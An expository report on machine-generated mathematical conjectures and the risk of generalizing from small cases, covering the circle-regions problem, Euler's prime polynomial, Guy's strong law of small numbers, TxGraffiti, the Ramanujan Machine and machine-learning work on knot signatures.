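# Machine-Generated Conjectures and the Risk of Generalizing from Small Cases

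## What it means for a pattern to hold in every case checked

A machine-generated conjecture is a general statement that a computer program proposes after finding a pattern in a table of computed examples. Programs have proposed mathematical conjectures since the 1980s, and language models now do so too. Some of these conjectures have been proved, but others are false even though they fit every example in the table. Mathematicians knew about this risk long before computers, and a standard example can be drawn with only a circle and a ruler.

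Put n points on the edge of a circle and draw a straight line, a chord, between every two of them. Place the points so that no three chords cross at the same spot. How many regions do the chords cut the disc into? One point gives no chords and so 1 region. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The obvious guess is that each new point doubles the count, so that n points give 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions and six points give 32. Six points give 31. (Spacing the six points evenly makes things worse: the three long diagonals then meet at the centre and only 30 regions remain.)

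The counts below come from OEIS's *A000127*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of number patterns.

| Points | Regions | Doubling predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 57 | 64 |
| 8 | 99 | 128 |
| 9 | 163 | 256 |
| 10 | 256 | 512 |

The true formula is R = 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Edsger Dijkstra's *A solution designed by A. Blokhuis* (1986) gives a short proof. Suppose the chords are drawn one at a time. A new chord that crosses m earlier ones is cut into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two, so each chord adds one region plus one more for every crossing it makes. The empty disc is a single region, so the total is 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. Each pair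 of points has one chord, so there are C(n, 2) chords. Each set of four points produces exactly one crossing, because only one of the three ways to pair them gives chords that cross inside the circle, so there are C(n, 4) crossings. For six points, the total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The formula doesn't involve doubling, so its agreement with doubling in five cases in a row needs an explanation. Dijkstra found one in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. The region count for n points equals the sum of the first five entries in the row that starts 1, n − 1, and the whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. When n is 5 or less, the row has at most five entries, so the count is the sum of the whole row and must be a power of two. For n = 6 the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the final 1, giving 31 instead of 32. The gap then widens quickly. For ten points the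 row has ten entries and is symmetric, so its first five add up to half the total. The count is therefore 256, which is a power of two again, but doubling predicts 512.

### Five terms

A *conjecture* is a precise general statement that someone proposes as true without a proof, such as "n points always give 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions" in the circle problem. The *checked range* is the set of cases in which someone has confirmed the statement by computation, here n = 1 to 5. A *counterexample* is a case in which the statement is false, here n = 6.

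*Enumerative induction* means inferring a general statement from the fact that every examined case agrees with it. In his note, Dijkstra calls it "Poor Man's Induction". Mathematical induction, by contrast, is a method of proof that shows that a statement holds in the first case, and that whenever it holds in one case it must hold in the next. The region formula is proved by an argument of this kind, since a new chord adds one region plus one per crossing no matter how many chords are already there. Counting regions in five drawings establishes no such link from one case to the next.

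The doubling conjecture about the circle fails on the next case after the ones that suggested it, and a careful person could find the counterexample by hand in a few minutes. A *late failure* is a conjecture whose first counterexample lies far beyond the cases that suggested it. The Pólya conjecture, a claim about how many prime factors numbers tend to have, first fails at 906,150,257, too far out for anyone checking cases by hand to reach.

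### Why one case outweighs a million

The doubling conjecture makes a claim about every n, so a single counterexample disproves it, however many other cases agree. Five agreeing cases do not prove it, because they fit the true formula equally well. Checking every n up to a million would rule out many rival formulas, but not those that first differ from the conjecture at n = 1,000,001.

A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, however old. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states roughly that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with the language model Claude Fable 5, as Adamczewski (2026) recounts in *OEIS Open*. A counterexample must meet the conjecture's conditions, though.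 *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026), a pseudonymous survey of such disproofs, warns that a claimed counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture appears to be invalid because the AI system used an object that doesn't meet them.

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, faced the same asymmetry when building a test of language models on open problems. Earlier tests asked a model to produce an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, which a program then checked. Adamczewski calls such checking one-sided because a program can confirm that an object works, but a model cannot succeed if no such object exists. For a universal claim the one-sidedness is reversed, because a program can confirm a counterexample but can never confirm, by trying cases, that none exists. Adamczewski's test therefore accepts only a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, written in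 Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step.

### Euler's forty primes

A pattern can mislead even when it holds in forty cases, eight times as many as in the circle example. In *Extract of a Letter from the Elder Mr. Euler to Mr. Bernoulli*, which the Berlin Academy printed in 1774, Leonhard Euler pointed to the sequence 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71 and so on, whose general term is 41 − x + x². He found it remarkable because "the first forty terms are all prime numbers". (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) Modern authors usually write the formula as n² + n + 41, which shifts the counting by one, so the forty primes run from n = 0 to n = 39.

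Euler rightly made no claim about the forty-first term. At n = 40 the formula gives 40 × 40 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41. The same thing happens if 41 is replaced by any number q, since n² + n + q equals q² at n = q − 1. A run of primes from such a formula therefore cannot last beyond n = q − 2. Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, note that only six values of q reach that limit: 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 and 41. A theorem thus explains the long run for q = 41, but it guarantees primes only up to n = 39.

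Most values are still prime after the first failure. Heffernan and colleagues list only 14 composite (that is, non-prime) values among the 61 from n = 40 to n = 100. A sceptic in Euler's day who tested "always prime" on five values of n picked at random from that range would have had about a one in four chance of seeing only primes. The number of composite values does not catch up with the number of primes until n = 2336. A false general law can hold in most cases over a long range, and spot checks are a weak defence against such a law.

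The same forty values also support the true statement that no value of n² + n + 41, however large n is, has a prime factor smaller than 41. Suppose a prime p of at most 37 divides the value at n, and let r be the remainder when n is divided by p. The values at n and r differ by a multiple of p, so p must also divide the value at r. But r is less than 37, so that value is in Euler's table, where every number is a prime of 41 or more, and p cannot divide it. The finite table is enough to prove the statement for every n because the remainder argument reduces each n to a case in the table. The table gives equal support to the claim that every value is prime, but no such argument extends that claim to every n.

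Heffernan and colleagues also generalize from checked cases. They prove that 41 × 41 is the only perfect square among the values, and they rule out cubes with the help of algebra software. They searched for fifth, seventh, ninth and eleventh powers up to n = 1,000,000 and found none, which "emboldens us to conjecture" that no odd power above the third ever appears. The conjecture is modest and respectable, and they give the checked range next to it, so a reader can see what kind of support it has.

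### The strong law of small numbers

The number theorist Richard Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns of this sort in an article for the *American Mathematical Monthly* and proposed a half-joking law to account for them: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Mathematicians study an enormous number of sequences, and nearly all of them begin with small whole numbers. Because there are very few small whole numbers, many unrelated sequences must start alike.

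A set of teaching slides by James Mahoney uses the opening 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to show that different sequences can begin with the same terms. The counting numbers start this way, and so do the prime powers, which continue 7, 8, 9, 11. The narcissistic numbers do too. Each of these equals the sum of its digits when every digit is raised to the power of the number of digits. They include every number from 1 to 9, and the next is 153 (1 + 125 + 27).

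Some patterns hold for longer before they fail. Weisstein's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* repeats an example from Guy's second collection, published in 1990. In it, a formula raises e, about 2.718, to the power (n − 1)/2 and rounds up to a whole number. Starting from n = 0, it gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two. The next Fibonacci number is 89, but the formula gives 91. The formula's values before rounding grow by a factor of about 1.649 per step and the Fibonacci numbers by about 1.618, and rounding hides the difference for ten terms.

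Under Guy's law, small cases can suggest a pattern that later fails, but they can also look irregular and hide one that holds later on. *Law of small numbers*, on the prime number reference site PrimePages, quotes Guy's alternative wordings, including "Capricious coincidences cause careless conjectures" and "Initial irregularities inhibit incisive intuition". Some patterns in Guy's collections are genuine, and Mahoney's slides, which draw on those collections, ask the audience to sort each pattern into genuine or coincidental. PrimePages advises finding a proof, or at least a heuristic argument, before making a conjecture.

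### Conjectures by the thousand

A person who follows that advice has usually thought about why a pattern might hold before announcing it. A program that works from a table often has no other information, and it can compare a vast number of formulas with the same few rows. By Guy's reasoning, some of those formulas will match by coincidence.

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, which proposes inequalities about graphs (networks of points and connecting lines) and then looks for graphs that violate them. After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures remained that held on all 348,207 test graphs. More than three quarters of those graphs are very small, because the test set includes all 273,193 connected graphs with nine points or fewer. It also includes many larger and deliberately awkward graphs. The first problem Pastorek lists with such systems is that a conjecture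 can hold on every graph in the collection and still be false because "the dataset simply lacks the structure that breaks it".

A proof would remove the doubt, and AI systems have become good at finding proofs, but they still leave many conjectures undecided. The best model in Adamczewski's full run proved or disproved 147 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, most of them obscure, on a budget of $50 per conjecture. An automated prover settled fewer than half of the 100 machine-made conjectures in *MECA* (2026). For the conjectures that remain open, the cases already checked are most of the evidence.

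Mathematicians disagree about how strong that evidence is. Michael Law's *The Strong Law of Small Numbers* discusses the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for starting numbers up to about 3 × 10²⁰, but Law writes that next to the infinitely many numbers left over, "our evidence means nothing at all". Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who has long championed computer experiments, argues against overstating such cautionary tales in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law* (2016). If Law is right about what we should believe, and not only about what has been proved, then a search that finds no counterexample to 6,522 conjectures gives us no reason to believe any of them. That seems too strong,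 but it is hard to say how much evidence the search does provide.

The rest of this report tries to answer two questions. How often do conjectures that programs generate from computed cases turn out to be true? And when a conjecture has held in every case checked, what should we believe about the unchecked cases?

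## How programs build conjectures from tables and formula searches

Long before language models, programs made conjectures in two main ways. Some started from a table of mathematical objects and looked for inequalities that held in every row. Others started from a single number, such as π, and looked for a formula whose value matched its digits. Both methods produce candidates, statements that fit the computed cases but that nobody has yet tested on others. A person can follow either method by hand on a small scale.

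### Inequalities from a table of graphs

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines connecting them, called edges. An *invariant* is a number or property of a graph that does not depend on how the graph is drawn or labeled. The number of vertices, n, is an invariant. So is the independence number, α, the largest number of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Counting vertices is trivial, but finding α is very hard for large graphs, so mathematicians want bounds on α in terms of quantities that are easier to compute.

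Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, an influential program for finding such bounds, in the mid-1980s. Davila (2024) describes how it worked in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*. Graffiti stored a database of graphs and the values of their invariants. The user picked a target invariant, such as α. The program then combined the other invariants into expressions using a fixed set of arithmetic operations, tested each expression as an upper or lower bound on the target, and discarded any bound that failed on a stored graph.

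Davila has developed a descendant, TxGraffiti, since 2016. It fits bounds instead of assembling them piece by piece. Its table has one row per graph and one column per invariant, plus true/false columns for properties such as being connected. To bound α from above, the program takes another column x, assumes that the bound has the form α ≤ m·x + b, and computes the best m and b. If xᵢ and αᵢ are the values in row i, it solves this problem:

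minimize the sum over all rows of (m·xᵢ + b − αᵢ), subject to m·xᵢ + b ≥ αᵢ in every row.

The quantity in brackets is the *slack* in row i, the amount by which the bound exceeds the true value. The constraints make the bound hold in every row, and the minimization makes it as tight as possible overall. Minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities is called a *linear program*, and standard software solves small ones almost instantly. Lower bounds work the same way with the inequality reversed.

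### A worked example

The cycles C4, C5 and C6 are rings of four, five and six vertices, and the complete graph K4 has four vertices all joined to one another. Their values of (n, α) are (4, 2), (5, 2), (6, 3) and (4, 1). We want a bound of the form α ≤ m·n + b.

The values of n add up to 19 and the values of α to 8, so the total slack is 19m + 4b − 8. C4 requires 4m + b ≥ 2, and C6 requires 6m + b ≥ 3. Adding 2.5 times the C4 inequality to 1.5 times the C6 inequality gives 19m + 4b ≥ 9.5, so the total slack is at least 1.5. It equals 1.5 only when both inequalities hold with equality, which happens at m = 1/2 and b = 0. C5 and K4 also satisfy the resulting bound, so the program outputs α ≤ n/2.

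The four-vertex star, a centre joined to three outer vertices, violates this bound. Its outer vertices have no edges between them, so α = 3, while n/2 = 2. If we add the star as a fifth row and run the program again, the best line is flat and gives α ≤ 3. The five-vertex star has α = 4, so it violates that bound too. A third run, with both stars in the table, gives α ≤ n − 1.

| Graph | n | α | Slack in α ≤ n/2 | Slack in α ≤ 3 | Slack in α ≤ n − 1 |
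|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| K4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Four-vertex star | 4 | 3 | −1 (fails) | 0 | 0 |
| Five-vertex star | 5 | 4 | −1.5 (fails) | −1 (fails) | 0 |

The last bound is true for every graph with at least one edge, because a set of vertices with no edges between them cannot contain both ends of an edge. But nothing in the third run distinguishes it from the two false bounds. In each run, the program solved the same kind of problem and returned a line that lies on or above every stored point. It did not use the argument about the two ends of an edge, which isn't in the table.

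The first bound, α ≤ n/2, fails for the stars but is a theorem for *regular* graphs with at least one edge. A graph is regular if every vertex has the same number of neighbours, which is true of C4, C5, C6 and K4 but not of the stars. Suppose every vertex has r ≥ 1 neighbours, and take an independent set of α vertices. Then r × α edges join these vertices to the other n − α vertices, which are the endpoints of at most r × (n − α) edges. So α ≤ n − α, and therefore α ≤ n/2.

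TxGraffiti can find the missing condition because it solves a separate linear program for each true/false column, using only the rows where that property holds. If the table had a "regular" column, TxGraffiti would propose α ≤ n/2 for regular graphs no matter how many stars were added. One of its actual conjectures is stronger. It states that in a regular graph with at least one edge, α is at most the matching number, which is the largest number of edges no two of which share a vertex. The matching number is never more than n/2 because each edge uses two vertices. Davila reports that mathematicians have since proved this conjecture.

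### Touch and the Dalmatian rule

When a table has many columns, TxGraffiti often generates dozens or hundreds of bounds for a single target that hold in every row, and most of them are of no interest. It ranks them by *touch number*, the number of rows in which the bound is exact. In the worked example, α ≤ n/2 was exact for C4 and C6 in the first run, so its touch number was 2. If a bound has a high touch number, lowering it for all graphs would make it false for many known ones.

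Touch measures how tight a bound is, but it is a weak guide to whether the bound is true. The three bounds in the example each had a touch number of 2 when the program produced them, and two of them were false. A line lowered as far as it will go generally touches at least two points, so a touch number of 2 is almost automatic for bounds of this form.

The second filter is Fajtlowicz's *Dalmatian rule*, which removes bounds that add nothing to those already accepted. In Graffiti, a new bound had to hold for every stored graph and improve on the accepted bounds for at least one of them. When a new bound made an old one redundant, the program dropped the old one. TxGraffiti uses a simpler, one-pass version. It goes through the candidates in order of touch and accepts a bound if it is exact on some graph where no accepted bound is exact yet. If a later bound is exact on the same set of graphs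 as an accepted one, the program keeps it as an alias, a different way to describe that set, and it discards the remaining candidates.

For the six graphs above, the rule would accept α ≤ n/2 for regular graphs, which is exact on C4 and C6, and α ≤ n − 1 for connected graphs, which is exact on the two stars. It would reject α ≤ 4, which also holds for all six graphs, because that bound is exact only on the five-vertex star, where α ≤ n − 1 is already exact. Neither accepted bound is exact on C5 or K4, so the rule would also accept a bound that was exact on either graph.

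Ermelinda DeLaViña's Graffiti.pc, which came between Graffiti and TxGraffiti, kept the expression-building approach and gave the user more control. The user chooses which invariants and operations the program may combine and how large the expressions may grow. With generous settings, a run can take hours, and it has no natural stopping point because larger expressions keep producing bounds that the accepted ones don't already imply. Graffiti.pc can also propose sufficient conditions, such as "if a graph has this simple feature, then it has that property". Some of its conjectures stayed open for a long time. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves numbers 141, 142 and 143 on DeLaViña's public list.

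TxGraffiti always stops because it has a fixed table and a fixed number of linear programs to solve. Computing all the invariants takes 30 to 60 minutes but happens only once, and each query afterward takes minutes. The newer Python package can also fit bounds with several invariants at once. The website uses one by default, since Davila found that longer formulas were harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof. A 2026 preprint by Davila, which Pastorek cites, introduces another program, Graffiti³. The preprint's subtitle is *Compact theory libraries for automated mathematical discovery*, and the TxGraffiti paper had listed curating such libraries as future work.

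### What a row counts for

The evidence for a TxGraffiti conjecture is that it holds in every row of the table. Davila calls such a statement "table-true" and reserves the word "theorem" for statements with a proof. This is enumerative induction on carefully chosen cases. The working table has only a few hundred graphs, but they include extreme constructions and standard counterexamples from the literature, so they may well be a harder test than many thousands of typical graphs. When someone refutes a conjecture, the refuting graph goes into the table and the program runs again, as with the stars above.

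The table may still lack the graph that would refute a conjecture, which is the problem Pastorek lists first. It may also contain a miscalculated invariant, which can rule out a true conjecture or make a false one look exact, so Davila recommends recomputing the few rows on which a conjecture depends. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) presents four TxGraffiti conjectures that had held on hundreds of graphs and that no one had managed to prove or refute.

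Sometimes a mathematician quickly finds the reason for a pattern. TxGraffiti once conjectured that in connected graphs where no vertex has more than three neighbours, the total domination number γₜ is at least two thirds of the Randić index R. Here γₜ is the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every vertex in the graph has a neighbour in the set, and R is the sum of 1/√(d × d′) over all edges, where d and d′ are the numbers of neighbours at the two ends. Davila guessed that the "three" was a special case of Δ, the largest number of neighbours any vertex has, and proved that γₜ ≥ 2R/Δ in general. Each vertex in the set is a neighbour of at most Δ vertices, so γₜ is at least n/Δ, where n is the number of vertices in the graph. A short calculation shows that R is at most n/2, and the bound follows. The pattern in the table came from the way both quantities depend on n, which doesn't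 appear in the conjecture.

### Formulas from matching digits

The other family of programs searches for formulas for constants. Its best-known member is the Ramanujan Machine, from the Technion in Israel, which Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, describe. They named it after Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down many remarkable formulas for constants as conjectures. The program looks for *continued fractions*, expressions of the form

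a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …))),

where aₙ and bₙ come from polynomials in n with whole-number coefficients. The main algorithm searches from both sides of the equation and looks for places where they meet:

1. Choose many pairs of simple polynomials for aₙ and bₙ. Compute each continued fraction to about ten digits and store the results in a hash table, which lets a computer look up a value in roughly one step.
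2. Choose a constant, such as e, and many simple expressions in it, such as e/(e − 2). Compute each one to ten digits and look it up in the hash table.
3. Recompute both sides of every match to higher precision, and discard the pairs that no longer agree.
4. Repeat at still higher precision, remove duplicates, and publish what is left as conjectures.

With a million continued fractions and a million expressions, checking every pair would take 10¹² comparisons, while using the hash table takes about two million computations. Two unrelated numbers agree to ten digits about once in 10¹⁰ tries, so roughly a hundred of the 10¹² pairs would match by accident, which is why step 3 matters.

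Raayoni and colleagues also tried a second algorithm, which treats the coefficients of the polynomials as adjustable quantities and moves them step by step to shrink the gap between the two sides. Solutions that involve fractional coefficients are plentiful, so a later stage pulls the coefficients towards whole numbers. Both algorithms found this formula:

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

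Stopping after one, two, three and four terms gives 3, 11/4 = 2.75, 49/18 = 2.7222… and 261/96 = 2.71875. The value of e is 2.71828…, and over the first 200 terms, each further term adds about two correct digits on average.

The formula has a short proof. Number the stopping points from n = 0. Each new numerator is n + 3 times the previous numerator minus n times the one before it, and the denominators follow the same rule. For n = 2, that gives 5 × 11 − 2 × 3 = 49 and 5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 18. The denominators 1, 4, 18 and 96 are 1 × 1!, 2 × 2!, 3 × 3! and 4 × 4!, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. The numerator that goes with the denominator m × m! is

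m × m! × (1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/m!) + 1.

So far the pattern has been checked in only four cases, but some algebra shows that if both expressions are correct at two successive stopping points, the rule makes them correct at the next. They are therefore correct at every stopping point. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/m! + 1/(m × m!). The terms up to 1/m! are the start of the standard series for e, and the last term shrinks to zero as m grows, so the continued fraction equals e.

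The search's evidence for a conjecture is agreement between digits. Raayoni and colleagues estimate that in a search space of 10⁹ possibilities, the chance of a random match to more than 50 digits is below 10⁻⁴⁰. They tested conjectures to as many as 2,000 digits, but still say that this kind of accuracy can't replace a proof. Their estimate covers only matches between unrelated numbers, not expressions that are close for some mathematical reason but unequal.

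A graph conjecture makes a claim about infinitely many graphs, of which the table holds a few hundred. A formula for e claims only that two numbers are equal, so each matching digit narrows the possible gap between them. After 2,000 matching digits, the gap can be no larger than about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. That seems to me the main reason to trust the Ramanujan Machine's output more than a typical inequality that holds for every graph in a table. But the matching digits don't prove that the two numbers are equal or explain why they should be.

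### How many of the formulas have proofs

Most of the early formulas now have proofs, but there seems to be no full count. Raayoni and colleagues posted their first batch in 2019, and within a few months other mathematicians had proved every formula in it. The team then moved on to harder constants. In its list of May 2020, all 13 new formulas for π had proofs, while none of the 11 new formulas for π² did. One of the 11 was

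8/π² = 1 − 1/(7 − 24/(19 − 135/(37 − …))).

Later formulas were often proved many at a time. *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* (2022) reported that a computer could prove several of the conjectures automatically with almost no effort. Yamamoto's *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine* (2024), written at a Tokyo high school, proved 38 of them, 31 from a single theorem.

That theorem also proves the formula for 8/π². It covers continued fractions with three adjustable numbers p, q and r. The terms are aₙ = f(n + 1) − f(n) and bₙ = −2 × f(n) × (n + r), where f(n) = n(n + p)(n + q), and the value of the fraction is 4 divided by a certain infinite sum. Setting p = q = 0 and r = −1/2 produces the terms above, 1, 7, 19, 37 for aₙ and −1, −24, −135 for bₙ. The infinite sum becomes 1/(1/2)² + 1/(3/2)² + 1/(5/2)² + …, which is known to equal π²/2, so the fraction equals 8/π².

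The project's website, The Ramanujan Machine, still describes most of its results on π² and on Catalan's constant (1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …) as unproven, but its notes appear to date from 2022 or earlier, so they leave out Yamamoto's proofs. Proofs of individual formulas have also continued to appear. *A Rigorous Proof of a Ramanujan Machine Identity for −π/4* (2026) proves one of the project's formulas, and *Analytic Proof of a Quartic Continued Fraction Identity for 8/π²* (2026) proves a continued fraction for 8/π².

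By the summer of 2026, simple formulas were no longer much of a challenge for AI. The Ramanujan Machine Group (2026), in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI*, published eight formulas whose proofs it was holding back, along with two open conjectures. The group explained that the formulas were complicated mostly because AI "can immediately prove most simple forms". *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports correct proofs of all eight formulas. The team graded 137 submissions on them, of which 54 had a correct written proof. These results are little evidence of how often a formula found by matching digits is true, because the group had chosen formulas it could already prove.

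The open conjectures are a fairer test, though there were only two. One, that a certain integral built from a polynomial attached to a knot equals 4π²/85, had only numerical support until a participant proved it in Lean. The other, which remains open, concerns the common factors of two number sequences that Roger Apéry used to prove that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, is irrational.

A proof that a formula is true may not show how it relates to other formulas. In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) looked for what formulas for π have in common. They used language models to extract formulas from 455,050 papers and confirmed 385 of them numerically. An algorithm then proved relations among 360 of these, and 166 came from a single *conservative matrix field*. This is a grid with a small matrix attached to each step between neighbouring points, chosen so that multiplying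 the matrices along any route between two points gives the same result. Each of these 166 formulas corresponds to a path through the grid in a fixed direction.

One of the formulas that Raz and colleagues linked was an early find of the Ramanujan Machine, 4/(π − 2) = 3 + 3/(5 + 8/(7 + 15/(9 + …))). It is equivalent to a formula that Gauss published in 1813, 4/π = 1 + 1/(3 + 4/(5 + 9/(7 + …))). The hash-table search found it by matching digits, which gave no sign of the connection. Most of the formulas in the 2026 challenge came from exploring matrix fields of this kind, so the project's newer conjectures start from a known structure as well as from matching digits.

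## How trained models and language models find patterns

TxGraffiti and the Ramanujan Machine only find patterns whose form someone chose beforehand, such as a straight-line bound or a continued fraction. A neural network trained on the same kind of table, by contrast, can approximate almost any relation between the columns. But training produces numerical weights, not a statement that anyone could try to prove, so someone still has to find out what the network's predictions depend on and turn that into a conjecture.

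### Predicting the signature of a knot

The best-known example is from knot theory. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković et al., 2021) describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney looked for a link between algebraic and geometric invariants of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. One of its algebraic invariants is the *signature*, σ, a whole number computed from a surface whose edge is the knot. The geometric invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one *hyperbolic* geometry (one with constant negative curvature), so its volume and the lengths of loops in it are invariants too. Before the project, mathematicians knew of no connection between the signature and these measurements.

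The team computed both kinds of invariant for the roughly 1.7 million knots with at most 16 crossings and about a million knots from random diagrams with 80 crossings. They then trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots outside its training data, the network gave the exact signature 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline. Its wrong predictions were all off by exactly 2, the smallest possible error because knot signatures are always even.

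The team then used *attribution*, which means working out which inputs drive a network's predictions. For each measurement, they calculated how sharply the network's error changed when that measurement changed slightly, and averaged the result over the dataset. Three measurements stood out, and a new network that received only those three was as accurate as the first.

All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Picture the knot as a rope. One loop on the rope's surface, the meridian, goes once around the rope, and another, the longitude, runs once along its whole length. If you cut the surface along both loops and lay it flat, you get a parallelogram whose sides are two complex numbers, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude. By convention λ is a positive real number, so the three inputs are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. The mathematicians combined them into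 one new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ)/|μ|²,

where Re is the real part. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle, and it moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. For the knot that tables list as 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Its signature is −8. Across the data the slope was close to twice the signature, and a straight-line fit from the slope alone again predicted 78% of signatures correctly. The slope therefore captured everything about the signature that the network had extracted from the dozen measurements.

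In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that the network's part in this was small. He splits the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, the first prediction and the attribution. The mathematicians chose the measurements, invented the slope, and wrote and repaired the conjecture. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough to relate a dozen inputs to one output, without a network of 200,000 parameters. The straight-line fit supports this, but that fit works only on the slope. A line fitted to the original measurements could not have revealed a quotient like λ/μ, so the team would still have needed a method that handles nonlinear relations.

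### The first conjecture and its repair

The slope and 2σ rarely agree exactly, so the mathematicians wanted to know how far apart they can get. Their first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported it.

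A conjecture of this form is harder to refute than the doubling rule for the circle. If the gap between 2σ and the slope is too large for some knots in a finite table, you can raise c₁ or c₂ until they all fit. A refutation needs an infinite family of knots in which the gap keeps growing and the volume does not. The mathematicians had an idea of where to look. They generated about 36,000 knots solely to refute the conjecture, and they succeeded. They made the knots by joining the ends of braids with four, five or six strands. In these braids, neighbouring strands cross 3 to 10 times in a row, and the whole pattern repeats up to ten times.

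Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*, explain the failure with a simpler family of knots. The family is made from one knot by cutting three strands that run in the same direction, giving the bundle q full twists and rejoining the ends. Once q is large, each further twist lowers the slope by about 9 and 2σ by about 8, so the gap grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit no matter how many twists are added, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ makes the inequality hold for the whole family.

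With ℓ strands, each twist lowers the slope by about ℓ². It lowers 2σ by the same amount if ℓ is even, but by only ℓ² − 1 if ℓ is odd. Someone who tested the conjecture by twisting only two or four strands would never have seen the gap between the slope and 2σ grow.

Adding twists also makes the circle around the strands a shorter and shorter loop in the hyperbolic geometry. The *injectivity radius*, inj(K), picks this up. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot in the space around the knot (leaving out a region next to the knot itself) without wrapping round and touching itself. The repaired statement, which the mathematicians proved, says that there is a constant c such that for every hyperbolic knot

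|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K)/inj(K)³.

As twists are added, inj(K) shrinks and the right-hand side grows, so the bound allows the gap. A second theorem restores a bound that depends only on volume, if the slope is first corrected for each very short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

The original datasets lacked knots with a very small injectivity radius. Davies and colleagues note that the radius tends not to be particularly small in practice, and crossing counts suggest why. A full twist of three strands takes six crossings, so a knot with 16 crossings has room for about two, and a random diagram with 80 crossings is unlikely to contain many in a row. A dataset ten times as large, drawn in the same way, would probably have supported the false conjecture just as well. In describing the method, the 2021 *Nature* paper says that the results hold only for the distribution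 the examples come from, not for all the objects in question.

The same caution applies to the constant c in the theorem. The theorem guarantees that some c works. The team suggests that c = 0.3 may be enough, but this is based only on the knots they computed, where the largest ratio was about 0.234, found among the specially built braids.

Such repairs are common. Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle (2024) point out in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* that an expert also had to refine an earlier string theory conjecture, produced with simpler machine-learning methods, after counterexamples appeared. They describe the path from trained model to theorem as a back-and-forth between the model and a human.

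Davis grants the network a larger role in the *Nature* paper's second result, which concerns *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*. Each polynomial belongs to a pair of permutations. The *combinatorial invariance* conjecture, then about 40 years old, is that one can compute the polynomial from an unlabelled diagram of the permutations between the two. Some of these diagrams have hundreds of thousands of points. Attribution showed that certain edges mattered more than the mathematicians expected, which led them to prove a formula that works when one splits the diagram in a particular way. After checking about 3 million diagrams for permutations of up to seven objects and more than 130,000 for eight and nine, they conjectured that every split of the same general kind works.

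### A language-model agent runs the loop

In the knot project, people chose the data, read the attribution scores and thought of the twisted braids. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly all of this work to a language-model agent. A person supplies a broad mathematical objective, a budget and perhaps some literature. The agent then picks something a small model could learn to predict, generates examples with mathematical software, trains the model and examines what its predictions depend on. From this it writes a conjecture, compares it with known results and searches for counterexamples. It uses any it finds in the next round of training. The agent can attempt a proof at any point, and every proof goes through an adversarial review.

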